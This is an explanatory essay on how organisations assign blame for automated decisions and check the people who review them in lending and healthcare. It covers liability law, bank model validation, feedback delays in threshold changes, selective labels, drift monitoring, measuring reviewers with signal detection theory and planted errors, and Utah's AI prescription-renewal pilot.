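The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it takes the blame, while the technology and the company that built it keep their reputations. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where investigators criticised the operators although the control room had given them misleading information about a valve.

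The loan officer who misses a misread payslip is in the same position if the lender allows three minutes per file and the screen doesn't show the payslip. The record names the officer, who made the last decision, but not the people who chose the software and set the workload. Salgado-Criado questions the assumption that somebody must be personally responsible for every automated decision. When a lift injures a passenger, the manufacturer or the maintenance company may be liable even though nobody decided that the lift should fall.

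Under American malpractice law, a doctor's liability depends mostly on whether they gave the care a reasonable doctor would have given. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen, 2019) explains that a doctor who follows an AI's unusual recommendation and harms the patient may therefore be liable, even if the AI is usually right. A doctor who ignores a correct but unusual recommendation and gives standard care is probably safe. This encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of the AI's value.

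Jurors may be more likely to blame a radiologist for missing a finding if an AI had flagged it. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public whether a radiologist who missed a brain bleed had met the duty of care. About 56% said no if the radiologist had worked without AI, 73% if an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had rejected the flag, and 50% if the AI had missed it too. Participants judged short written cases, without the lawyers and expert witnesses of a trial. But a radiologist who knows about such attitudes has a reason to accept doubtful flags, which would send more healthy patients for further tests.

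Hospitals and suppliers can also be liable. A hospital may be at fault for choosing unsuitable software, failing to maintain it or giving its staff too little training. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha (2024, *New England Journal of Medicine*) advise hospitals to negotiate, before buying, over who pays for harm, since a supplier's standard contract may put that cost on the hospital. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient can then claim against the software's maker without proving negligence, but must still show that the software was defective and caused the injury.

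The legal scholar Jennifer Oliva proposes placing duties directly on the vendors of insurers' software. Under her plan, as Monahan (2026) explains in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, US states would require vendors to prove that a coverage algorithm works before insurers can use it, and to monitor it afterwards. State offices with data scientists and health researchers would enforce the rules. Because states would be regulating a product instead of an insurance plan, the rules might also reach large employers' plans, which state insurance laws usually can't, though Oliva accepts that courts could disagree. The proposal would not cover everything at issue in the nH Predict case, because even if a vendor proved that its software predicts lengths of stay accurately, an insurer could still punish staff who let patients stay longer.

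An organisation can reduce unfair blame by writing down, before anything goes wrong, who is responsible for each kind of failure. The model's owner could answer for payslips the model misreads, the head of lending for officers' workloads, and the officer for ignoring a document that was on the screen. Once an officer reports that there isn't enough time to review files properly, the organisation should no longer blame them for the resulting mistakes.

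### How banks divide the work

Banks commonly divide these responsibilities among three lines. The first is the business unit that owns the model, such as the lending department. It uses the model and monitors its results. The second is a group of independent validators who test the model and can restrict or reject it. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board and checks whether the owners and validators did their jobs.

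In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, set out the standard approach to checking models in guidance known as SR 11-7. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means criticism from informed people who can get the model changed. These reviewers must be expert enough to find problems, have no stake in the model's approval, and have enough standing that managers act on what they say. They examine the model's reasoning and data, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened.

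Making a review team independent on the organisation chart does not by itself protect it from pressure. In early 2012, JPMorgan's validators approved a new risk model for a trading unit in its Chief Investment Office. The bank's inquiry later found evidence that they had hurried the review under pressure from the unit. The model, which staff ran partly by copying figures between spreadsheets, roughly halved the unit's measured risk. The unit lost more than $6 billion that year, though mostly because of its trades rather than the model.

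In April 2026 US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 with more flexible guidance, intended mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a language model that summarises the same application for the loan officer. The summary can mislead the officer as badly as the score can, so a careful bank would have its validators test both.

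### Hospital committees and the organisation in the loop

Many hospitals give this work to a committee of clinicians, data scientists, lawyers and managers. Duke Health's committee, described by Armando Bedoya and colleagues in 2022, reviews a model at several points, including after a silent trial, in which the software runs on real patients' data but staff don't see its output. The committee can therefore stop a poor model before it affects anyone's care.

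Few hospitals have Duke's resources. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias.

| | Credit model in a large bank | Sepsis alert in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The lending department | The emergency or intensive-care department |
| Independent challenge | Full-time validators outside lending | A committee, often of people with other full-time jobs |
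| Check on the challengers | Internal audit | Possibly none |
| Evidence of errors | Missed payments, but not for refused applicants | Patients' outcomes, which treatment has changed |
| Outside pressure | Regular examinations by banking supervisors | Less specific, and partly voluntary |

A hospital could separate roles as the bank does, but on a smaller scale. The doctor who championed a sepsis alert shouldn't also lead the review of whether it works, and someone outside the committee should check each year that the committee followed its own rules. The hospital has one advantage over the bank, because the nurses and doctors who see the alerts also see the patients and can tell the committee when the alerts don't match the patients' conditions.

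A committee that meets only to approve purchases will miss most of what happens afterwards. Thomas Herrmann and Sabine Pfeiffer's proposal to keep the "organisation in the loop" addresses this by making managers and teams, as well as individual users, responsible for adapting the system and the work around it. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that an organisation should reconfigure or replace software that staff have to correct repeatedly, a point similar to the EDPS's warning about frequent intervention.

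Herrmann also treats interventions as a way to learn. In one example, software predicts that a factory pump is about to fail. The operator has a spare pump ready and deliberately ignores the warning to find out whether the prediction is right. A hospital can't experiment on patients this way, but a ward team could meet each month to discuss alerts that nurses overrode and compare them with what happened to the patients. The team needs paid time for the meeting, and a manager with the authority to change staffing or switch off the alert needs to attend. Herrmann supports the approach with examples and earlier research, but not with a trial comparing organisations that use it with those that don't.

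A small hospital or credit union may not be able to afford its own validators. It could share validators with similar organisations, which would also let the organisations compare how the same product performs in different places. It would still need someone on site, day and night, with the authority to turn the software off.

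## Using human corrections to change the model and its rules

When a loan officer corrects a payslip that the software misread, the lender still has to find and fix the same error in applications from other employees of the same company.

### From one override to a change in the system

Suppose the officer's override is one of 45 in three months that cite wrong pay figures for this employer's staff. An analyst checks every application that includes one of the employer's payslips and finds 72 in which the software misread the payslip, including 27 that no officer corrected. The lender repairs the software and reconsiders those 27 applications.

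| Step | What happens | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The officer saves the software's output and version, the new decision, the reason and the evidence | The officer |
| Check | A second person compares the payslip with the extracted figure; months later, the lender adds whether the borrower repaid | An auditor outside the lending team |
| Pool | An analyst groups overrides by reason and looks at similar cases that nobody overrode | The model's owner, who decides whether there is a fault |
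| Change | Engineers make the change and test it on old applications | Validators for the model or its training data; the credit committee for the threshold; the head of lending for a rule |
| Release | The new version runs beside the old one, then replaces it | The model's owner, who can also restore the old version |

Recording a reason can be quick. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes an alert called COMPOSER, which nurses answer by choosing a response from a list. They closed only about 5.9% of the alerts without choosing a response. But each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month, whereas a loan officer who overrides ten decisions a day might just click the first reason on the list.

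The payslip check in the table shows within minutes whether the software misread the payslip. The repayment check is weak evidence of whether a single override was right. If 8% of borrowers normally default, an officer who approves someone at twice that risk will still seem to have been right 84% of the time.

The reason for the overrides should determine what the lender changes. If officers keep approving reliable applicants just below the approval threshold, it may be too high. If they keep overturning refusals of people on parental leave, a rule may be treating leave as unemployment. If the model underrates self-employed people, it may need more training data about them. Retraining would be the wrong response to the payslip fault, because the model would learn that people with low recorded pay from this employer are good borrowers and would overrate them once someone repaired the payslip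 reader. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that correcting technical errors can sometimes restore a clinical model's performance.

### How large a correction, and how late

A lender can test a repaired payslip reader the same day, but it has to wait months to learn whether a new threshold was right, and it could overcorrect in the meantime.

Let x(t) be the deviation from the target in period t. Each period, the organisation corrects by k times the deviation it saw d periods earlier:

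x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Here k is the gain and d is the delay. The deviation shrinks to zero only if

0 < k < 2cos(dπ/(2d+1))

The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one period and about 0.24 with a delay of six. Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0* credits the condition to Kuruklis and to Levin and May's *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976).

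Suppose a lender targets an 8% default rate, but a weaker economy raises the rate to 9% for loans made from month 0 onwards. The lender learns the default rate for each month's loans six months later. Every month, its credit committee moves the score threshold enough to change the default rate by k times the latest observed deviation from 8%.

| Loans made in month | Default rate with k = 0.2 | Default rate with k = 0.5 |
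|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 8 | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| 11 | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| 14 | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| 18 | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| 22 | 7.6% | 11.8% |
| 26 | 8.2% | 14.8% |
| 31 | 8.6% | 5.7% |

With k = 0.5, the lender reaches its target in month 8. But the committee is still looking at loans from months when 9% defaulted, so it tightens the threshold for six more months and refuses many people who would have repaid. It then sees very low default rates and loosens the threshold for too long. Each swing is larger than the last, and by month 33 the formula gives an impossible negative default rate.

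With k = 0.2, the swings shrink slowly, and the default rate still falls to 7.5% in month 45. To avoid any oscillation, k must be at most d^d/(d+1)^(d+1), a condition that Berezansky and Braverman (2009) cite in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems*. For a six-month delay, this limit is about 0.057. With k = 0.05, the default rate falls steadily to 8.3% after two years and never drops below the target.

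The committee could do better by changing the threshold only every seven months, so that it sees the effect of each change before making the next. There would then be no delay in the formula's sense, and even with k = 0.5, the rate would be 8.5% from month 7, 8.25% from month 14 and about 8.1% from month 21. It could also use an earlier signal, such as missed first payments, if that signal predicts defaults well.

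A gain that is safe now can become unsafe if the data start to arrive later. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives an engineering example. A simulated controller followed its target almost perfectly, but when the researchers added a slow actuator, the part that carries out the controller's commands, the system became unstable with the same settings. For the lender, k = 0.2 works with a six-month delay but not with an eight-month one, for which the limit is about 0.18.

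The equation simplifies by assuming the committee ignores the corrections it has already made, whereas a sensible committee would allow for those whose results haven't arrived. It also assumes that the threshold always has the same effect, that the economy doesn't change after month 0, and that officers don't respond to a stricter threshold by overriding more refusals.

It also leaves out random variation. If the lender makes 500 loans a month and the true default rate is 8%, the monthly figure will usually fall between about 5.6% and 10.4%, so a single month at 9% is no reason to act. Averaging six months of loans narrows the range to about 7–9%, but the data would be two or three months older on average, so the lender would need a lower gain.

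### Outcomes that nobody sees

Selective labels are outcomes that an organisation knows for only some cases because of its own earlier decisions. For example, the lender has no repayment data for applicants it refused, and a hospital sees test results only for patients it tested. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems (2025)* cites research showing that evaluating a credit model on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

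*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data on this from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally refuse. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants approved in the usual way. Selection can't explain the whole gap. Monedo refused 18,047 people in the main dataset, and even if all of them would have defaulted, the default rate among all applicants in that dataset would have been only 58%. The random group probably differed in some other way too, such as when its members applied.

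Overrides add to the problem. Suppose officers approve 100 applicants with scores of 600 to 619, below the threshold of 620, and only 7 default. Other applicants in that range may be much riskier, because the officers chose those 100, perhaps after hearing about a new job. The lender could therefore be wrong to lower the threshold to 600 based on this result. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that statistical corrections become harder when staff override a score for reasons missing from the data. A lender that records the reasons therefore has a better chance of correcting for them.

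Random approvals solve this most directly. The lender could approve a random tenth of the applicants in the 600–619 range and compare their repayment with the target. The lender bears the losses, but borrowers can be harmed too. About 1,300 of Monedo's randomly approved customers fell seriously behind on a loan. A lender can reduce the harm by keeping these loans small and waiving late fees. It should also leave out anyone who clearly can't afford to repay, though it will then learn nothing about that group.

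Kozodoi and colleagues also tested a way to evaluate a model without approving more applicants at random. It uses earlier scores to estimate each refused applicant's chance of default, simulates outcomes at those rates many times, and averages the results. Using this method to choose how many applicants to accept raised estimated profit by about 8%. Adding inferred outcomes to the training data helped much less. Both methods depend on guesses about whether refused applicants would have repaid.

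*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to find out whether doctors were testing the right patients for heart attacks. The paper's model rated many untested patients as high-risk, but its inputs didn't include electrocardiograms (ECGs), which the doctors had. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients. A hospital that treated every disagreement with the model as a doctor's mistake would therefore have blamed some doctors for using information the model lacked.

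Doctors can't test patients at random to fill the gap, because the definitive test is invasive and can cause a stroke or kidney failure. Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead checked what happened to untested patients in the next 30 days. High-risk patients had serious heart problems at rates above the thresholds in clinical guidelines, so doctors had missed some of them. The researchers also compared shifts with different testing rates. High-risk patients who arrived during higher-testing shifts were 34.7% less likely to die in the following year.

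*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, by De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), suggests filling in some of the missing outcomes with experts' decisions where the experts consistently agree. This is cheap and puts nobody at risk, but if all the experts share a prejudice, the model will learn it.

### When an alert prevents what it predicted

Suppose a hospital's software warns staff about 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat them all, and only 10 deteriorate. In the records, 90 of the 100 alerts look false, although 30 of those 90 patients did well because the alert led staff to treat them.

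If engineers retrain the software on these records, it will give similar patients a risk of 10% instead of 40%. The alerts will stop, 40 of the next 100 patients will deteriorate, and the next retraining will bring the alerts back.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that repeated retraining can produce this kind of permanent oscillation between two scores. In their model, it happens when staff respond so strongly that a small rise in the score reduces the actual risk by at least as much. This corresponds to a gain of 2 or more in the earlier equation with no delay. With a weaker response, the scores can settle, but not necessarily at the level that prevents the most harm. The proof assumes that each retraining uses only the latest data. Keeping older records helps, but engineers must then work out whether a difference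 between years comes from treatment or from drift.

An alert may change the outcomes later used to judge it. After the sepsis alert COMPOSER was introduced, 9.49% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.39% that researchers estimated would have died without it. The estimate comes from a comparison over time, so other improvements in care may explain part of the difference.

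The clearest published examples are clinical, but a lender could create the same effect. If it offers a payment holiday to borrowers its software flags as likely to default, and the offer prevents defaults, the software will seem to have overestimated the risk.

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies (2023)* describes a hypothetical medical centre that uses a model to decide who should receive a treatment. The centre withholds the treatment from patients the model predicts will do badly, although they are the ones who would benefit. Those patients then do badly, so the model looks accurate. Similarly, a lender that charges risky borrowers much higher interest could cause some of the defaults it predicted.

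Liley and colleagues suggest a holdout group, a random set of patients for whom the hospital doesn't calculate the score. These patients' outcomes show what happens without the score, and engineers can train the next version on them. But these patients lose any benefit of the alert. If COMPOSER's estimated benefit is right, about 19 more patients would die in a holdout group of 1,000 patients with sepsis. Withholding an alert would be very hard to justify once staff have good evidence that it works, but may be acceptable when they don't know whether it does.

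A silent trial before launch avoids withholding a proven benefit, but it is a weaker comparison. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* describes a hospital study that compared ten months of silent operation with ten months of live alerts. Deaths fell among patients at the alert thresholds, but also among patients below them, so staff training or other changes may have been responsible. Whatever comparison it uses, a hospital should record which treatment followed each alert, so that it doesn't count a successful treatment as a false alarm.

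### When reviewers' labels copy the software

The insurer in the earlier fraud example flagged 585 claims at its lower threshold, of which 90 were fraudulent. Suppose investigators, influenced by the scores, confirm all 90 and also wrongly confirm 50 of the honest claims. The records then contain 140 "confirmed frauds", 36% of them wrong. About 24% of the software's flags appear correct, when the true figure is 15%, and retraining on these records makes it flag more claims like those 50. This is label contamination, in which the labels used to train or test a model partly reflect its own output or the judgements it is meant to improve on.

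According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the Epic Sepsis Model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

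In credit, the contamination can happen without a human reviewer. Some lenders use their current model to label refused applicants as likely good or bad borrowers, then train the next model on those labels. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that this spreads the first model's errors. Their method uses a different, simpler model to assign the labels. It skips refused applicants who are very unlike the approved ones, and labels only those the simpler model is confident about.

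When people supply the answers used to test software, it helps if they label cases blind, without seeing the software's output. An insurer can have an investigator who hasn't seen the scores judge a random sample of claims, then test the software against only those labels. In a hospital, radiologists can reread old scans without the software's marks, so no patient loses the software's help. Rereading still takes time away from current patients, and the hospital has to decide beforehand how it will contact a patient if the second reading finds a cancer that everyone missed.

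### Monitoring for drift

Even with clean labels, a model can become less accurate as patients, borrowers or working practices change. Monitoring should cover calibration and discrimination (how well the model ranks cases by risk).

A model can still identify which patients are likely to be admitted while its forecasts of bed demand get worse. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model, trained on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017, on visits from the following six years. Its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A manager who monitored only its discrimination score (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) would have thought the model was improving, because that score was 0.860 in the training period and averaged 0.875 afterwards.

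Retraining every six months raised the discrimination score to 0.893, while retraining every three months gave 0.892, so more frequent updates would have added work and risk with no visible gain.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation without changing them. Calibration often worsened before discrimination did. Missing or late inputs gave an early warning, whereas outcomes took time to reach the records. All four systems belonged to one organisation, so the order may differ in other hospitals. But missing data are easy to count, and a lender could count blank income fields while it waits to see whether borrowers repay. It could also watch for a sudden rise in overrides that give the same reason.

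Monitoring often seems to stop at launch, or at least its results seem to go unpublished. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, found that 66% of studies of sepsis software in use didn't report its live performance. Of the three studies that did, two found that performance had declined markedly.

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop levels in advance. A warning starts an investigation, and a stop level can lead to suspension. Retraining should follow only if the investigation shows that it would fix the cause. Investigating first matters especially for alerts, because a successful alert prevents some of the events it predicts, which worsens its calibration. If poor calibration triggered retraining automatically, a hospital could therefore lose an effective alert.

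### Approved updates to medical devices

A bank can usually let its own validators approve a new credit model, but a hospital normally has to send its doctors' corrections to the manufacturer of the medical device, which may need the regulator's permission to make the change.

In the United States, the FDA can approve some changes to a medical device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch.

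For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain mammography software on images from a new scanner, provided that sensitivity and specificity don't fall on a fixed set of test images. Changing the software to detect a different disease would need a new application. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating all the original pre-launch tests whenever a manufacturer refines a model, because a change that helps with one scanner could do harm with another.

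Liley and colleagues called an earlier FDA proposal for updates based on performance monitoring "potentially seriously flawed", because the monitoring data would include the effects of the existing software. An updated sepsis alert can meet every numerical target in a plan and still be worse than the old one if prevented cases are counted as false alarms in the test data. For software that prompts treatment, the manufacturer should therefore state in the plan where it will get outcomes that the alert hasn't changed, or how it will account for treatment.

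Even when the manufacturer follows an approved plan, the hospital should record the new version number and recheck its thresholds. An update that shifts the scores can create more second readings for radiologists, even if the new version is more accurate.

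## Testing whether the oversight works

A hospital can test an updated model on old cases before anyone relies on it, but it also needs to test the people who check the model. The override rate, the share of cases in which these people replace the software's output, is the easiest figure to collect about them, but it doesn't show whether they overrode the right cases.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

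Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 40 of them wrong. Two reviewers each check all 1,000, and each overrides 30.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Software errors corrected | 24 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 6 of 960 | 27 of 960 |
| Wrong decisions left | 22 | 64 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 7.5% |
| False-override rate | 0.6% | 2.8% |
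| d′ | 2.75 | 0.47 |

The hit rate is the share of the software's errors that the reviewer overrides, and the false-override rate is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overrides. Without a reviewer there would be 40 wrong decisions, so A removes almost half of them and B adds 24 more.

The last row comes from signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s for problems such as spotting aircraft on a noisy radar screen. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong the output looks. Impressions of correct outputs form one bell curve, and impressions of errors form another with the same spread but a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

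d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. For A, d′ is 0.25 − (−2.50) = 2.75. For B, it is −1.44 − (−1.91) = 0.47. A reviewer who overrode cases at random would have a d′ of 0.

A reviewer's willingness to override is separate from d′. If A overrode more readily with the same d′, the hit rate could rise to 80% and the false-override rate to 2.8%. A would then miss only 8 errors but reverse 27 correct decisions, leaving 35 wrong decisions instead of 22. This change is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a reversed correct decision. If the false-override rate is too high, a manager can ask the reviewer to override less readily, but raising a low d′ requires better information, more time or a different reviewer.

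### The test in order

These calculations require someone to know which 40 decisions were wrong, and normally nobody does. Suppose a hospital uses software to propose drug doses and has pharmacists check them.

Before testing the check, the hospital should write down the harm it is meant to reduce and how much of that harm is tolerable, such as "no more than 1 order in 1,000 reaches a patient with a dose that could cause serious injury". Otherwise the hospital can count trivial corrections as successes.

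The next test compares the error rates of the software alone, the pharmacists alone and both together. The software's proposals are already in the log, as long as the system saves them before a pharmacist changes anything. To measure pharmacists alone, other pharmacists work out the doses for a random sample of orders without seeing the proposals. A panel decides the correct doses. If the software alone gets 40 in 1,000 wrong and the pharmacists alone get 50 wrong, combining them improves accuracy only if together they get fewer than 40 wrong. The pooled experiments on people and AI suggest that the combination often doesn't beat the better of the two alone.

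The hospital then plants errors in the live queue to measure the share that reviewers catch. Real errors are too rare to measure this quickly, and some go unnoticed, whereas the hospital knows about every error it plants. The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones, including subtle ones, because reviewers would easily catch a dose a thousand times too large.

The test also shouldn't include too many planted errors. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the queue were full of planted errors, the pharmacists would therefore catch a larger share of errors than they do on an ordinary day.

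Planted errors test only for faults that somebody has thought of. To find others, a second pharmacist should recheck a random sample of real orders without seeing the software's proposal or the first pharmacist's decision. The sample must include accepted proposals, for the same reason that fraud teams need to sample unflagged payments.

The second pharmacist makes mistakes too. Reviewer A accepted 970 decisions, 16 of them wrong. If the second pharmacist rechecked them all, caught 75% of the errors and wrongly objected to 2% of the correct decisions, he or she would raise about 31 objections, of which 12 would be justified. A third person therefore has to settle the disagreements before anyone counts them as errors.

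Finally, the hospital breaks the results down by patient group, workload and time of day. An overall hit rate of 60% could be an average of 70% by day and 30% at night. In that case, the hospital would change the night shift rather than retrain everyone.

### How many cases a test needs

| What the hospital wants to know | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| A hit rate of about 60%, to within 10 points | 92 planted errors |
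| The same, to within 5 points | 369 planted errors |
| Whether a hit rate is 60% or 80% in two groups | About 80 planted errors in each |
| That serious errors affect under 1% of decisions, if the audit finds none | 300 audited decisions |
| The same, if the audit finds one | About 475 audited decisions |
| That they affect under 0.1%, if the audit finds none | 3,000 audited decisions |

The upper bounds in the rows with no errors found come from the "rule of three". If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. After a clean audit of 30 orders, the true error rate could still be about 10%. The rule assumes that the auditor would have recognised any error. If auditors catch only 75% of errors, the bound rises to about 4/*n*.

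Small groups need to be sampled separately. If 9 of 92 planted errors fall on the night shift and the pharmacists catch 4, the night-time catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%. The hospital should plant more of its errors at night, then weight the results when it calculates the overall catch rate.

### Trials in which reviewers adapt

A randomised trial can show whether introducing the software and its reviewers changes what happens to patients or customers. The usual design randomises cases, so the same reviewer sees the software's advice on some but not others. This assumes that advice on one case doesn't affect the reviewer's decision on the next.

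Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question that assumption. One of their examples is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a defendant's risk score only if the case number was even. A judge who wants to be consistent might ignore the score altogether, and the trial would then reveal little about a court that showed it every time. Raji and Liu model three ways in which the design of a trial can change how far people follow advice:

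- Exposure: people follow advice more when they see it more often. Suppose a loan officer starts to rely on a score only after seeing it in over 60% of cases. A trial that shows it in half of them will find no effect, even if the officer would follow it every time after a full launch.
- Capacity: people follow warnings less as the number of warnings rises. An investigator with time for 20 alerts a day can handle the 15 that arrive during a trial, but not the 30 that arrive afterwards.
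- Trust: people follow advice less after they have seen it fail. A trial of an early, error-prone version can therefore underestimate how much they will rely on a better one.

The third effect also complicates tests that use planted errors. Pharmacists who keep finding planted errors may come to distrust the software and override more of its correct proposals. The hospital should measure the false-override rate along with the hit rate.

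One remedy is to randomise at two levels. A bank could randomly assign officers to see the score in a quarter, half or all of their cases, then randomly select which of each officer's cases show it. Comparing the groups would show whether the amount of exposure to the score matters. Raji and Liu support their models with earlier psychology research and a simulation based on the Wisconsin data, so the strength of these effects among loan officers or pharmacists remains uncertain.

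Randomising officers rather than cases requires more officers, because decisions by the same officer resemble one another. With *m* cases per officer and a correlation of *r* between the same officer's decisions, the effective sample size is the number of cases divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. If 20 officers decide 500 cases each and *r* is 0.02, the 10,000 cases carry about as much information as 911 independent ones. With 40 officers deciding 250 each, they carry as much as about 1,670. The MASAI trial randomised women instead of radiologists, which is reasonable for counting cancers but weaker for learning how radiologists adapt. A trial should also last long enough for the novelty to wear off.

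### Planting errors in patients' care

Airports already test baggage screeners during live work, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener about each one immediately afterwards. Missing one of these images is harmless because the weapon isn't real. Planting wrong doses on real patients' charts could harm patients, because a pharmacist who caught 60% of the errors would let 40 of every 100 through.

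A hospital should never test oversight by altering the output for a real patient. It can use a fictional patient, or an old case with the identity removed, and have the system withdraw the order before anyone prepares the drug. The staff who run the test should first check that the system withdraws the order even when the pharmacist approves it, because pharmacists will often do so.

At six minutes each, 100 planted orders also take ten hours away from real patients. The hospital could suspend planting when the pharmacy is busy, but it would learn nothing about the busiest hours, when errors may be most likely to get through. A simulated busy shift, staffed with extra people, is a safer way to test those conditions.

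Planting errors also deceives the staff. Telling them that errors will be planted, but not when, removes most of the deception, although it may make them more alert and so inflate the share they catch. An ethics committee should approve the plan, and managers should agree not to discipline individuals over the results. Afterwards, someone has to remove the fictional orders from the hospital's records and from any data used to retrain the software.

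The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that real errors already get past reviewers and harm patients, who haven't agreed to that either. But if a hospital could learn the same thing by having reviewers assess old cases in a separate session, it has no good reason to interrupt live care.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, an AI service called Doctronic began renewing certain prescriptions for Utah residents at $4 each, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The state has temporarily waived certain rules so that the company can test the service. The software checks the existing prescription, asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health, and either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

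The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review:

| Phase | Renewals | Planned review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | All, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | All, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% each month, with a quarterly analysis of cases passed to physicians |

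Accounts of the plan differ. Nonalgorithmic and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describe 250 reviews for each group of medicines, not 250 in total. The agreement sorts its 192 medicines into nine classes, so this would mean 2,250 reviews before the software could renew all of them by itself.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest, which went to a second physician. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the AI referred cases to physicians on clinical grounds, they considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

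These figures are encouraging but don't show that the software is safe. The agreement rate is 100% minus the override rate, so it has the same weakness. Reviewers A and B both agreed with their software 97% of the time. A rate that high could mean that the AI is nearly always right, or that the physicians seldom notice when it isn't.

The way the company counted agreement also favours the AI. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, so this review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also examined the renewals that the first ones accepted, they might have objected to some. Both physicians relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they couldn't notice what it had failed to collect.

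Nonalgorithmic summarises an objection in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that centres on that last problem. The public documents don't show that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes, although some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests. The AI asks patients whether they have had the right tests, but a patient who has had the test may not know that the result was abnormal. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make access to health records a condition of the pilot.

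Nonalgorithmic also reported data for January to September, covering 2,317 requests, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Two physicians both disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns about 13 of the renewals they reviewed. The company reports no adverse events. By the rule of three, finding none in 600 renewals would still be compatible with a rate of 1 in 200, even if patients reported every problem.

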